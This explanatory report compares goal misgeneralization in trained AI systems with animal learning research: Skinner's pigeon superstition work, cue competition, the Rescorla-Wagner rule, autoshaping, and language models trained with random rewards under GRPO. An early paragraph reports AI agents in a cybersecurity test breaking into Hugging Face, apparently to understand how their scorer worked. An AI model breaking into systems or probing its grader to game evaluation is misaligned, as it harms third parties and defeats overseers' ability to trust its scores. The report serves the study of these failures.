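# Goal misgeneralization compared with superstitious conditioning and cue competition in animals

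## Background: pursuing the wrong goal, and how animals learn what predicts reward

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. It can happen when some feature or event, called a reward correlate, accompanied reward throughout training but was not what the reward was for. A system that has learned to pursue the correlate performs well until the correlate and the reward no longer occur together. Psychologists have studied a related problem in animals since the 1890s, namely which of the events around the arrival of food or a shock an animal learns about. Their experiments produced a set of named findings and an equation that closely resembles some of those engineers use to train neural networks. It is much less clear whether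 the findings predict what AI systems do or only provide terms for describing it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the incident by the outside evaluator METR, found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers. Developers who train systems on scores therefore have a pressing reason to find out what else a system can learn from the scoring. METR did not examine earlier incidents from training, so its finding does not show how the motive arose. The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations of that question.

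### Goal misgeneralization and the failures it resembles

Suppose a firm trains a household robot to do the laundry. The designers give it a reward of 1 whenever a dirty garment ends up in the washing machine and 0 otherwise, and they inspect the garments themselves, so the reward is correct. In every training home, the dirty clothes are on the bathroom floor and nothing else is. The robot learns to find any bathroom and load any make of machine. Then it goes to a customer who keeps dirty clothes in a basket and has left clean towels on the bathroom floor. The robot walks past the basket and washes the towels.

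The robot does everything competently except choose what to wash. Its training was confounded because dirt and the bathroom floor always occurred together. The robot would have received the same rewards whether its goal was to wash what is dirty or to wash what is on the bathroom floor.

A robot that fell down the first spiral staircase it met in a customer's house would be a different case, because it would have lacked the skill rather than pursued a wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this capability misgeneralization. They note that it is often the milder failure, since an incompetent system usually does less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. More skill does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using a model of its surroundings and a separate,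 biased estimate of what is valuable. Improving the model of the surroundings makes the system plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

Goal misgeneralization is also often confused with failures in which the reward itself was wrong. If the designers had tied the reward to a weight sensor in the drum, the robot might have learned to load bricks, because bricks would have earned reward. AI researchers call this specification gaming, or goal misspecification. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what the same act would have earned in training. Bricks would have earned full reward under the weight sensor, whereas a clean towel would have earned nothing from designers who inspect the garments. This test is harder to apply when the reward comes from human graders who disagree with one another and never saw the act in question. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)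 notes that the two faults can also combine, when a system learns from an imperfect reward and then generalizes badly from it.

Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as performing that task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire it, though words like "goal" and "pursue" suggest otherwise. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system has the capabilities that the intended goal needs in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. Provisionally, a system has a capability if a little extra tuning would bring it out.

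Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already given a slightly looser definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also reported the first demonstrations. In one of these, an agent in the video game CoinRun ran past the coin it was meant to collect. Their definition requires low reward in the new setting and behaviour that is more probable if the system is maximizing some reward than if it is following a fixed, unoptimized routine. A laundry robot whose camera could not distinguish dirty from clean at all would satisfy this definition but not that of Shah and colleagues, who would attribute its mistake to a missing capability. Animal experimenters also have to check for missing capabilities, because a pigeon that disregards a colour may have learned about something else instead or may see the colour badly.

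A correct reward does not fully determine which goal a network learns. Training selects the network's parameters, its internal numbers, by how well they score on the training data, and two sets of parameters can score equally well there but behave quite differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say that which set training finds then depends on the random numbers the network starts from and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to pursue a correlate of the reward that is simpler to learn than the intended goal or occurs more often than the reward.

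Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a result of this kind about honesty. A developer rewards a system for correct answers to questions the developer can check, and hopes for honest answers to the rest. An honest system earns full reward, but so does one that gives whatever answer the graders would judge to be true, provided the graders make no mistakes in training. So no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even with perfect feedback. A strategy could still have a good chance of producing one, and evidence about what learners tend to pick up can help estimate that chance.

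### Reinforcement learning, policy gradients and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that it gets more reward. The part that chooses actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is either the next token (a word or part of a word) or the whole answer.

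Policy-gradient methods let the policy try actions and make each one more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it scored. In its simplest form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out term by term, the update is

Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and Δθ for the change in them, η is a small positive step size, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, meaning the reward one would have expected anyway. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters so that action a becomes more probable in situation s. If r exceeds b, the action becomes more likely; if r falls short, less likely.

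The formula doesn't represent the reason for the reward. When the laundry robot picks up a dirty shirt from the bathroom floor and receives a reward of 1, the update strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, whether the network was responding to the dirt, the floor or both.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method for language models that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Many earlier systems obtained the baseline from a second network, often as large as the model itself, that learned to predict reward. GRPO does without one. It has the model write several answers to the same question (64 of them in the original work), scores each, and computes for answer i

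Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This number, the advantage, replaces r − b. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a needless flourish in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many samples, the credit cancels if the flourish is just as common in wrong answers, but it accumulates if the flourish is more common in correct ones.

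If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so GRPO makes no reward-driven update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, can still change the parameters. Some later versions of GRPO leave that penalty out.

This is common. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system built on GRPO, reports that the share of questions on which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training. The system discards questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and samples others until the batch is full. Added to the system's other changes, this raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50 per cent. Answers that closely resemble one another cause the same problem, which is why *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers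 for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) ties how well GRPO learns to how varied its sampled answers are.

### How animals learn what predicts reward

Experimenters study learning in animals with two basic procedures. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal precedes an outcome, whatever the animal does. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at meat powder without training, and after a bell had regularly preceded the powder, they salivated at the bell. In operant conditioning, the animal's behaviour produces the outcome. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat lifted a lever, and the cats learned to lift it. Thorndike's Law of Effect, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, holds that a response becomes more likely in a situation if satisfaction accompanied it there before, and less likely if discomfort did.

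Reinforcement learning resembles the cats' learning more than the dogs', but much of the best theory comes from Pavlovian work. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) gives a practical reason: an experimenter with a bell controls every trial, whereas a cat in a box decides when its next reward will come. The procedures also overlap, since a lever, a light or the box itself can all signal that food is available. A cue is any stimulus or feature that a learner could use to predict reward or to choose an action.

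Four findings from this research bear on goal misgeneralization:

- Adventitious reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour because reward happened to follow it, though the behaviour did not produce the reward.
- Overshadowing occurs when a cue that appears together with another from the start of training gains less control over behaviour than it would have gained alone.
- Blocking occurs when a cue gains little control because it joins another that already predicts the outcome, as Leon Kamin found with rats and foot shock.
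- Latent learning takes place without reward and shows in behaviour only when a reward makes it useful.

Overshadowing and blocking are both forms of cue competition, in which what an animal learns about one cue depends on the other cues present with it. To demonstrate overshadowing, an experimenter needs a comparison group trained on the cue alone. For blocking, the comparison group instead gets the same training with both cues together but no earlier training on the first cue. Without this group, the result might be ordinary overshadowing. Training on a cue alone also measures its salience, which is how easily a given learner learns about it.

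### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for how much an animal learns about a cue on a single trial. It remains the usual starting point for theories of cue competition:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − V_total)

V is the cue's associative strength, which measures how strongly the cue predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on this trial. α is the salience of the cue, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome; both lie between 0 and 1. λ is the maximum associative strength the outcome can support, which depends on the outcome's size and is 0 if no outcome occurs. V_total is the sum of the associative strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore the prediction error, the actual outcome minus the outcome predicted by all the cues together.

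In this example, a tone comes before food, the tone's associative strength starts at zero, and α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and λ = 100.

| Trial | Prediction before food | Prediction error | Change (0.2 × error) | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 64 | 12.8 | 48.8 |

The animal learns less on each trial than on the one before, because the food surprises it less. If no food came on a fourth trial, λ would be 0, and with β unchanged the strength would fall by 9.76.

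With a single cue, V_total equals V, and the rule works the same way as older theories in which each cue had its own error. But when two cues occur together, they share one error, so whatever one cue already predicts reduces what the other can gain. Pearce and Bouton regard this use of the summed prediction as by far the rule's most important feature.

The rule has well-known gaps. For example, if an experimenter plays a tone many times with nothing after it, the animal is later slower to learn that the tone predicts food. The rule with a fixed α cannot produce this effect, because the tone's strength starts at 0 and the outcome is 0, so the error is 0 and nothing should change. In Nicholas Mackintosh's rival theory of 1975, attention to a cue rises and falls with how well the cue predicts the outcome, and each cue again has its own error. Most later theories have nonetheless kept some form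 of error correction.

### Three grades of correspondence

The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the policy gradient have a similar form. Both multiply a learning rate by the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. This similarity may mean a great deal or very little, so this report distinguishes three grades of correspondence between an animal finding and an AI system.

The strongest grade of comparison is a shared update rule. One equation describes both learners, so whatever follows from it holds for both, to the extent that the equation is true of the animal. The delta rule, an early method for training a single layer of artificial neurons, meets this standard. It changes each connection by a rate times the input times the gap between the target and the summed output. If every cue is an input that is either on or off, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Rescorla called the two "virtually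 identical" in 1988, in a passage quoted in Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026).

A comparison gets a weaker grade when the same experimental change alters behaviour in the same way in both learners, but through different mechanisms. GRPO may be an example. Once every sampled answer earns the reward, learning from reward stops, much as a rat under the Rescorla-Wagner rule learns nothing new from a shock it already fully expects. But the rat's expectation under that rule is a sum over the cues present, whereas GRPO's baseline is the average score of a group of answers and is calculated without reference to cues. Predictions that depend on the sum, such as how two cues will share credit, therefore need to be tested in GRPO before anyone relies on them there.

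If two cases match only in how they are described, the comparison between them is just an analogy. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with human evolution, which selects for reproductive fitness but has produced people who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. But natural selection works on populations over generations rather than on one learner through its own rewards, and the comparison provides no experimental result to look for in a neural network.

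The philosopher Rothschild makes the fullest recent case that animal conditioning and deep learning really are related. In Pavlovian conditioning an animal learns to predict, as a network does when it is trained to guess the next word. Operant conditioning corresponds to reinforcement learning, which in many systems also relies on prediction. The network learns to estimate future reward, using its own later estimates as the target, and then uses these estimates to choose actions. The activity of dopamine cells in mammalian brains tracks errors in predicted reward in much the same way. One gradual, error-correcting method also now works for vision, language and games. Associationists (psychologists who explain learning by the strengthening of links through experience) always said roughly that such a method could do this, and their critics denied it.

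The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton has objected that learning from labelled examples does not happen in nature. Rothschild grants this for literal labels but replies that the next moment of experience can serve as the label for the last prediction. That seems a fair answer, but his argument from machines to minds holds only if the machines are good models of minds. He also deliberately compares what the two kinds of learner do rather than how they do it in detail. This comparison gives good reason to look for shared patterns, but it cannot show that a particular training algorithm follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

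Two of the limits Rothschild sets matter a great deal for cue competition. The first is that deep networks owe much of their success to architecture that no associationist envisaged. Their layers build features from the raw input, so a cue's salience can change during training. The second is that slow, error-driven training can produce a language model that, in use, does something much more like reasoning than conditioning. A model may ignore a redundant cue because training gave the cue little weight, as with Kamin's rats, or because it inferred from the text it was given that the cue adds nothing, and we cannot always tell which from behaviour alone.

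## Pigeons fed by a clock: was Skinner right about superstition?

Adventitious reinforcement occurs when a reward strengthens behaviour that did not produce it. The standard example is a short experiment that B. F. Skinner published in 1948 as *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner used a clock to feed hungry pigeons and reported that most of them developed rituals, as if the rituals brought the food. Other laboratories soon repeated the observation, and his explanation seemed so natural that for two decades few people looked closely at what the birds were doing. Researchers who later did so came to a different conclusion.

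### Skinner's eight birds

Skinner kept each pigeon at 75 per cent of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A timer swung a hopper of grain into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers' counts of them agreed perfectly. One bird made two or three anticlockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as though lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung the head and body from side to side. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been prominent before the food began to arrive on schedule. The other two birds did nothing as distinct.

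Skinner thought the cause was obvious. The hopper appears while the bird happens to be doing something, say turning left. Food strengthens whatever behaviour it follows, so the bird turns left more often. That makes it more likely to be turning left when the hopper next appears, which strengthens the turn again. Many turns go unrewarded, and food sometimes arrives when the bird is doing something else, but the turn becomes dominant as long as it is strengthened more than it is weakened. The turn only has to come shortly before the food; it doesn't have to cause it. The same is true of the policy-gradient update, except that it subtracts a baseline and Skinner's account has none.

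The process should work best when the gaps between feedings are short. Skinner asked his readers to imagine a hundred photographs of a pigeon, each taken two seconds after the hopper withdrew. Most would show the bird near the hopper, facing the place where it had been. A hundred photographs taken after ten seconds would show the bird all over the cage. So when the gap is short, the bird is likely to be doing much the same thing at the second feeding as at the first, and it has less time to repeat the movement without reward. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so, though in one bird he could stretch the gap to two minutes without weakening a ritual that was already established.

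Skinner followed one bird further than the others. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew, over many hours of food at one-minute intervals, into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner turned off the clock and gave no more food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. He restarted the clock and the hop came back. He then extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the clock again, but now the bird began walking about the cage, and the hop never reappeared. Skinner's account predicts this change, because the food had by chance reinforced a different response.

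The published evidence for this is thin. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the only measurements in Skinner's paper come from the hopping bird. Steele (2019) notes in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that the paper also omits, among other things, the number of sessions and how close in time each ritual came to the food. The timing is the most serious omission, because the explanation works only for behaviour that tends to occur just before the hopper arrives.

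### What the birds were doing, second by second

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) calculated how likely pigeons were to do each of 16 activities in each second after food. They kept six pigeons at 80 per cent of their normal weight and gave four of them free food on two schedules. On one, food came every 12 seconds. On the other, the gap varied between 3 and 21 seconds and averaged about 8. Two of these four birds later had to earn their food by pecking a lit disc on the wall once 12 seconds had passed. The other two birds only ever earned their food this way. Each session lasted 64 feedings, and two of the birds had more than 100 sessions on a single schedule. Simmelhag watched every session and pressed buttons to record which activity the bird was doing.

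Once the birds had settled down, their behaviour between feedings fell into two parts. Soon after eating, they engaged in what Staddon and Simmelhag call interim activities, such as pecking at the floor, turning in quarter circles, flapping their wings, sidling along the wall or walking about with the beak touching the ceiling. The mixture differed from bird to bird. Later in the gap, each bird began its "terminal response" and usually kept it up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, this response started six to eight seconds after the last feeding. All four birds given free food ended up pecking at the wall around the hopper as their terminal response. Only Bird 29 had a different terminal response before that, holding its head in the food opening throughout its first schedule and changing to pecking on its second.

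The terminal response followed the likelihood of food quite closely. The variable schedule contained no gaps between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds was certain to wait another 8. Two birds pecked slightly less during that stretch, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles. Having to peck the key for food mattered much less. Birds that had to do so showed much the same sequence as birds fed regardless of what they did, and Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the requirement mainly fixed where a bird pecked.

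These records are awkward for Skinner in more than one way. The interim activities hardly ever coincided with food. A pigeon that flaps its wings four seconds into a 12-second gap has eight seconds to wait, and by then it is doing something else, so it is hard to see how food arriving by chance could have kept the flapping going. Yet these were often the most eye-catching things the birds did, especially early in training, and Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that some of Skinner's rituals were of this kind. (The hop was not, since that bird hopped right up to the moment of feeding.)

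The terminal response did coincide with food, but it was the same in every bird. If accidental pairings with food had selected it, different birds should have developed different responses, as Skinner reported in his own pigeons.

That second argument is weaker than it looks. Skinner conceded that feeding a bird every 15 seconds in effect rewards the limited set of things pigeons tend to be doing 15 seconds after a meal. If hungry pigeons all tend to do the same thing at that point, accidental pairings with food will strengthen the same behaviour in all of them. The order in which the behaviour developed is much harder to reconcile with his account. In their first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food accompanied this behaviour most often, so it should have grown stronger. Instead it dropped out abruptly and pecking replaced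 it. Bird 49 had its head in the opening for more than 90 per cent of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions, and in the eighth it switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. Steele calls this a direct contradiction of Skinner's explanation, and it does seem to be one, because food can't have strengthened a peck that had not yet occurred.

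Staddon and Simmelhag's first explanation was Pavlovian. Food makes pigeons peck, the time since the last meal signals food, and so the birds come to peck at that time. Psychologists call this stimulus substitution, because the signal produces the response that the food itself would produce. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this explanation was incomplete, because it did not explain why Bird 29 kept its head in the opening for so long or why the birds directed their pecks at the wall. They therefore proposed a more general account, modelled on evolution by natural selection. One set of principles determines what behaviour a situation produces before any reward has acted on it, and reward then selects from that behaviour.

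### The same routine in every bird

In 1985 Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tried to settle the disagreement with nine experiments. They began by giving four pigeons food every 15 seconds in a large chamber. All four did nearly the same thing. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then spent the rest of the interval moving along the wall that held it, bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side, swinging their necks and bumping the wall with their breasts. None pecked the wall. The routine appeared within the first two sessions.

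Skinner's pendulum swing and sideways hop are both recognizable as parts of this routine. Some birds swung their necks more than others, and some scratched more at the wall. Timberlake and Lucas think Skinner noted whichever movement stood out in each bird and missed the pattern the birds shared.

They then tried to create conditions that favoured Skinner's explanation. They trained two birds to peck the wall for food and two to turn in circles, gradually lengthened the gap between rewards to 15 seconds, and then gave food regardless of what the birds did. Pecking and turning were both frequent when the change came, so food should often have followed them by chance and kept them going. Both declined rapidly and the wall routine took over, although the birds that had learned to turn continued to move around more than the others. The observer did not know which bird had learned which behaviour.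 Another four birds went through 12 sessions without food, until they barely moved. When the free food returned, they resumed their old routine, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had developed a new one.

Making food depend on the routine also made little difference. When Timberlake and Lucas delivered food as soon as a bird had stayed by the hopper for three seconds, while holding the number of feedings constant, the birds did not consistently spend more time there. If reliably rewarding the behaviour hardly changes it, occasional accidental rewards are unlikely to have produced it. Food might still bring out the routine and accidental rewards then maintain it. Timberlake and Lucas admit they cannot rule this out, but they argue that the birds' behaviour should then have grown more different from bird to bird as each had its own accidental rewards, and their impression was that it became more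 uniform with time.

In the same experiments, Timberlake and Lucas saw very little of the pecking that Staddon and Simmelhag had reported. One of four White King pigeons pecked persistently, and of four White Carneaux given 50 sessions, two eventually pecked in about a fifth of the observations. The birds' behaviour also depended on where the food was. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for seeds. Timberlake and Lucas conclude that frequent free food triggers the species' food-seeking behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts of it appear. They are less sure what the wall routine is for, though they note that young pigeons step, bump and bob in a similar way when they beg to be fed.

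If that is right, other species on the same kind of schedule should behave differently. *Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) compared male and female pigeons, then tested roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. None of the four experiments produced individual rituals like those Skinner described. The doves behaved much like pigeons, according to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, whereas the chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, which is how their wild relatives find food.

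### What is left of adventitious reinforcement

Most of the evidence that people still offer for Skinner's mechanism concerns behaviour that once produced food. An experimenter trains a pigeon to peck a key for food, then delivers the food for free and watches whether the pecking lasts. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) cites several experiments in which three earned rewards were enough to keep a bird pecking once food became free. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many other such experiments pecking fell, often almost to nothing. They add that some of the experiments that found persistence used coloured or flashing lights, and a light that comes before food can make a pigeon peck for reasons unrelated to accidental reinforcement.

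Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, got round this by choosing a response with no obvious role in a pigeon's feeding. Two cameras tracked the bird's head, and a computer defined an invisible sphere, three centimetres across, near the back of the chamber and slightly above the bird's normal standing height. Three pigeons first got free food every 15 seconds and developed the familiar routine at the hopper wall. None was seen to touch the sphere. They then learned to raise their heads into it for food. Finally, the food was free again for 20 to 33 sessions.

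By the end, all three birds tended to set off towards the sphere after eating and return to the wall well before the next feeding, two of them very consistently. Slow forgetting does not explain this well, because the third bird's trips had almost disappeared by the 18th session and then partly recovered over the next nine. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the trip had become the first link in a behaviour chain, maintained by the food that regularly arrived at its end. This is probably the best case for adventitious reinforcement in pigeons. Even here, though, accidental reinforcement maintained a habit that a real reward had created, and in the last seconds before food, when Skinner's mechanism should be strongest, the birds were back in their ordinary routine at the wall.

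Free reward doesn't do much to sustain old habits in people. Therapists often treat harmful behaviour by giving the patient attention, food or breaks on a timetable, whatever the patient does. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a pooled analysis of single-patient studies in which this treatment strongly reduced problem behaviour, whereas it should have entrenched the behaviour if accidental pairings were powerful. They know of no case where the treatment produced a new ritual. They also describe a laboratory study in which 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived regardless, and only three of the students developed consistent superstitions.

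Accidental coincidences between behaviour and food may affect animals less than Skinner supposed, because animals can often tell what they have caused. In Peter Killeen's 1978 experiment, a lit key sometimes went off because a pigeon had pecked it and sometimes went off by itself. The pigeon then pecked one of two side keys to indicate which had happened, and was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the test with six birds and varied the event. The birds were most accurate when a light went off and least accurate when food was delivered, so Skinner's account, which is about food, may still be partly right. But the birds had no general bias towards reporting that they had caused the event. The bias appeared mainly when the key for that answer was on the side they already preferred.

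### Pecking a light that cancels the food

The light that complicated the key-pecking experiments has also been studied separately. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds before each delivery of grain, which came whatever the pigeons did. Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Birds that saw the light and the food in the reverse order, or separately, did not reliably peck. The procedure became known as autoshaping because the birds seemed to train themselves. Accidental reward might explain all the later pecks, but it cannot explain a bird's first, because food had not yet followed any peck.

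Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto‐Maintenance in the Pigeon*, removed that possibility too. The key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key, which turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. All ten birds trained under this rule from the beginning started to peck, and nine persisted. Other birds, whose pecks had at first been followed by food, kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials after the rule was introduced.

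This is called an omission procedure. In ordinary autoshaping, a bird gets fed whether it approaches the light or just waits for the grain, so its pecking does not show whether it is pursuing the signal or the food. Under omission, a peck cancels the food, so a bird should keep pecking only if it is pursuing the signal. The procedure also excludes Skinner's mechanism, because food never follows a peck within a trial. One could test an AI agent the same way by cancelling the reward whenever the agent makes contact with something correlated with reward.

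It may seem odd that the birds did not learn better in the course of 1,000 trials. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives one reason. Suppose a bird pecks on a fraction p of the trials. Food then follows the light on the remaining 1 − p, and if the learning rate is the same for food and for its absence, the light's associative strength settles around

V = (1 − p) × λ

A bird that pecks on half the trials leaves the light at half its maximum strength as a signal. More pecking weakens the signal, so the light attracts fewer pecks, which lets the signal recover. The mistake therefore limits itself but can persist, because every trial without a peck helps restore the light's power to attract pecks.

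Later experiments tested other explanations, including the possibility that the birds were pecking to turn the light off. In the original procedure the light went out just as grain arrived, so its going out might itself have become a small reward, and a peck produced it at once. Schwartz, in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), kept the light on until the grain was taken away, and for two of the four birds he also prevented pecks from turning it off. The four birds still pecked on between 47 and 66 per cent of trials, and the lowest of these rates was higher than those of 10 of the 13 birds in the original experiment.

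A second possibility was that pigeons can't learn that pecking loses them food. Their persistence would then reflect a missing capability rather than a wrong goal. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each bird a red key on which pecks cancelled food and a white key on which pecks made no difference, and made food follow the two keys equally often. The birds were sensitive to the loss of food caused by pecking, but they did not stop pecking.

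Part of the explanation may be that "pecking" covers two different behaviours. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams measured how long each peck lasted. A bird's first pecks were brief whatever the procedure, and rewarding pecks selectively changed how often long pecks occurred but not how often brief ones did. Schwartz and Williams propose that brief pecks belong to the pigeon's normal way of feeding and are brought out directly by food, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences. The birds also differed considerably, and one in the original experiment collected more than 90 per cent of the available food. The simulation in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* combines two learning systems and needs one group of settings for this pigeon and another for the rest. Most pigeons have some behaviour that responds to its consequences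 and some that mostly does not, and the two conflict under the omission rule, so it would be wrong to say that pigeons in general prefer the signal to the food.

### Two predictions for a learner given free reward

Skinner's account and Staddon and Simmelhag's make different predictions about any learner that receives reward regardless of what it does. If Skinner was right, training the learner several times from the same starting point should produce different behaviour each time, because different actions will happen to come just before the reward. If Staddon and Simmelhag were right, the runs should converge on something the learner was already disposed to do, and changing the outcome would require changing the learner or its surroundings, much as the hopper in the floor changed the pigeons' behaviour. In a language model, that disposition would come from earlier training. Researchers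 have since rewarded such models at random.

Even if every run produced the same habit, accidental reward could still be the cause. As Skinner noted about his own clock, behaviour that is common to begin with collects more accidental rewards than rare behaviour, so his mechanism can also favour the same habit every time. An experimenter therefore needs a record of what the learner was doing whenever reward arrived. If the behaviour that becomes a habit is the one reward followed most often in that run, accidents could have selected it. If it displaces the behaviour that reward had been following, as pecking did in Bird 49, something else must have produced it.

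## Language models rewarded at random

Skinner fed pigeons on a timer, regardless of what they were doing. A researcher can treat a language model in much the same way by using a coin toss to decide whether to reward each answer. The rewards must vary because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing when every answer earns the same reward. Surprisingly, random rewards improved some models' performance in mathematics almost as much as rewarding correct answers did.

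### Coin tosses that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer had a 50 per cent chance of earning a reward of 1. After 300 training steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong solution raised it by 24.1. Changing the chance of reward, even to one in a thousand, made little difference to the model's final accuracy, but when the chance was zero, accuracy stayed where it started.

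Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly performed the same or worse after training with random rewards, although OLMo 2 improved clearly when it was rewarded for correct answers.

The difference seems to lie in what the models did before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers. It could not run the code, so it wrote out a predicted output. These answers were right 61 per cent of the time, far more often than its answers in words alone. Under random reward, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 per cent. Accuracy also rose by 15 points without any training when Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with a statement that it would use Python. More code would not have helped one version of OLMo 2, which already wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers but was right only 21 per cent of the time when it did so and 40 per cent when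 it did not.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores behind this and several other reported gains from reinforcement learning. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues' own results support this. When they put a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8 per cent, about two points below its score after training with random reward. Much of the gain therefore probably came from a change in how the model approached problems it could already solve.

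### Why a random reward moves a model at all

In a policy-gradient update, the advantage multiplies the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. The coin ignores the answer, so the two factors are independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

average of (A × ∇ log π) = (average of A) × (average of ∇ log π) = 0

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so A averages zero. This rules out the simplest explanation of the result, that most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, because most of the penalized answers would then have been right too.

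An average of zero does not mean that the model stands still. Consider a learner that chooses between left and right, where either choice has an even chance of earning 1. Let p be its probability of choosing left. The learner stores this as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which start at 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 2, a left choice that earns the reward raises the log-odds by 1 − p, and one that earns nothing lowers them by the same amount. A right choice lowers them by p if it earns the reward and raises them by p if it doesn't. Here is one possible run:

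| Trial | Choice | Reward | Change in log-odds | Probability of left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | +0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | +0.62 | 75% |
| 3 | Left | 1 | +0.25 | 80% |
| 4 | Left | 0 | −0.20 | 76% |
| 5 | Left | 1 | +0.24 | 80% |
| 6 | Right | 0 | +0.80 | 90% |

In six trials the learner has gone from choosing left half the time to choosing it nine times in ten, although left is no better than right. If the first toss had gone the other way, the probability of choosing left would have fallen to 38 per cent. Over many runs, as many learners drift right as left.

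The drift slows as one choice comes to dominate. The average size of a change in log-odds is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when both choices are equally likely, 0.18 when one has a probability of 90 per cent and 0.02 when it has a probability of 99 per cent. A run that has drifted to one side therefore tends to stay there for a long time. Random reward can give learners that start undecided different habits, but a learner that starts out choosing left 99 times in 100 will usually still prefer left at the end of a short run.

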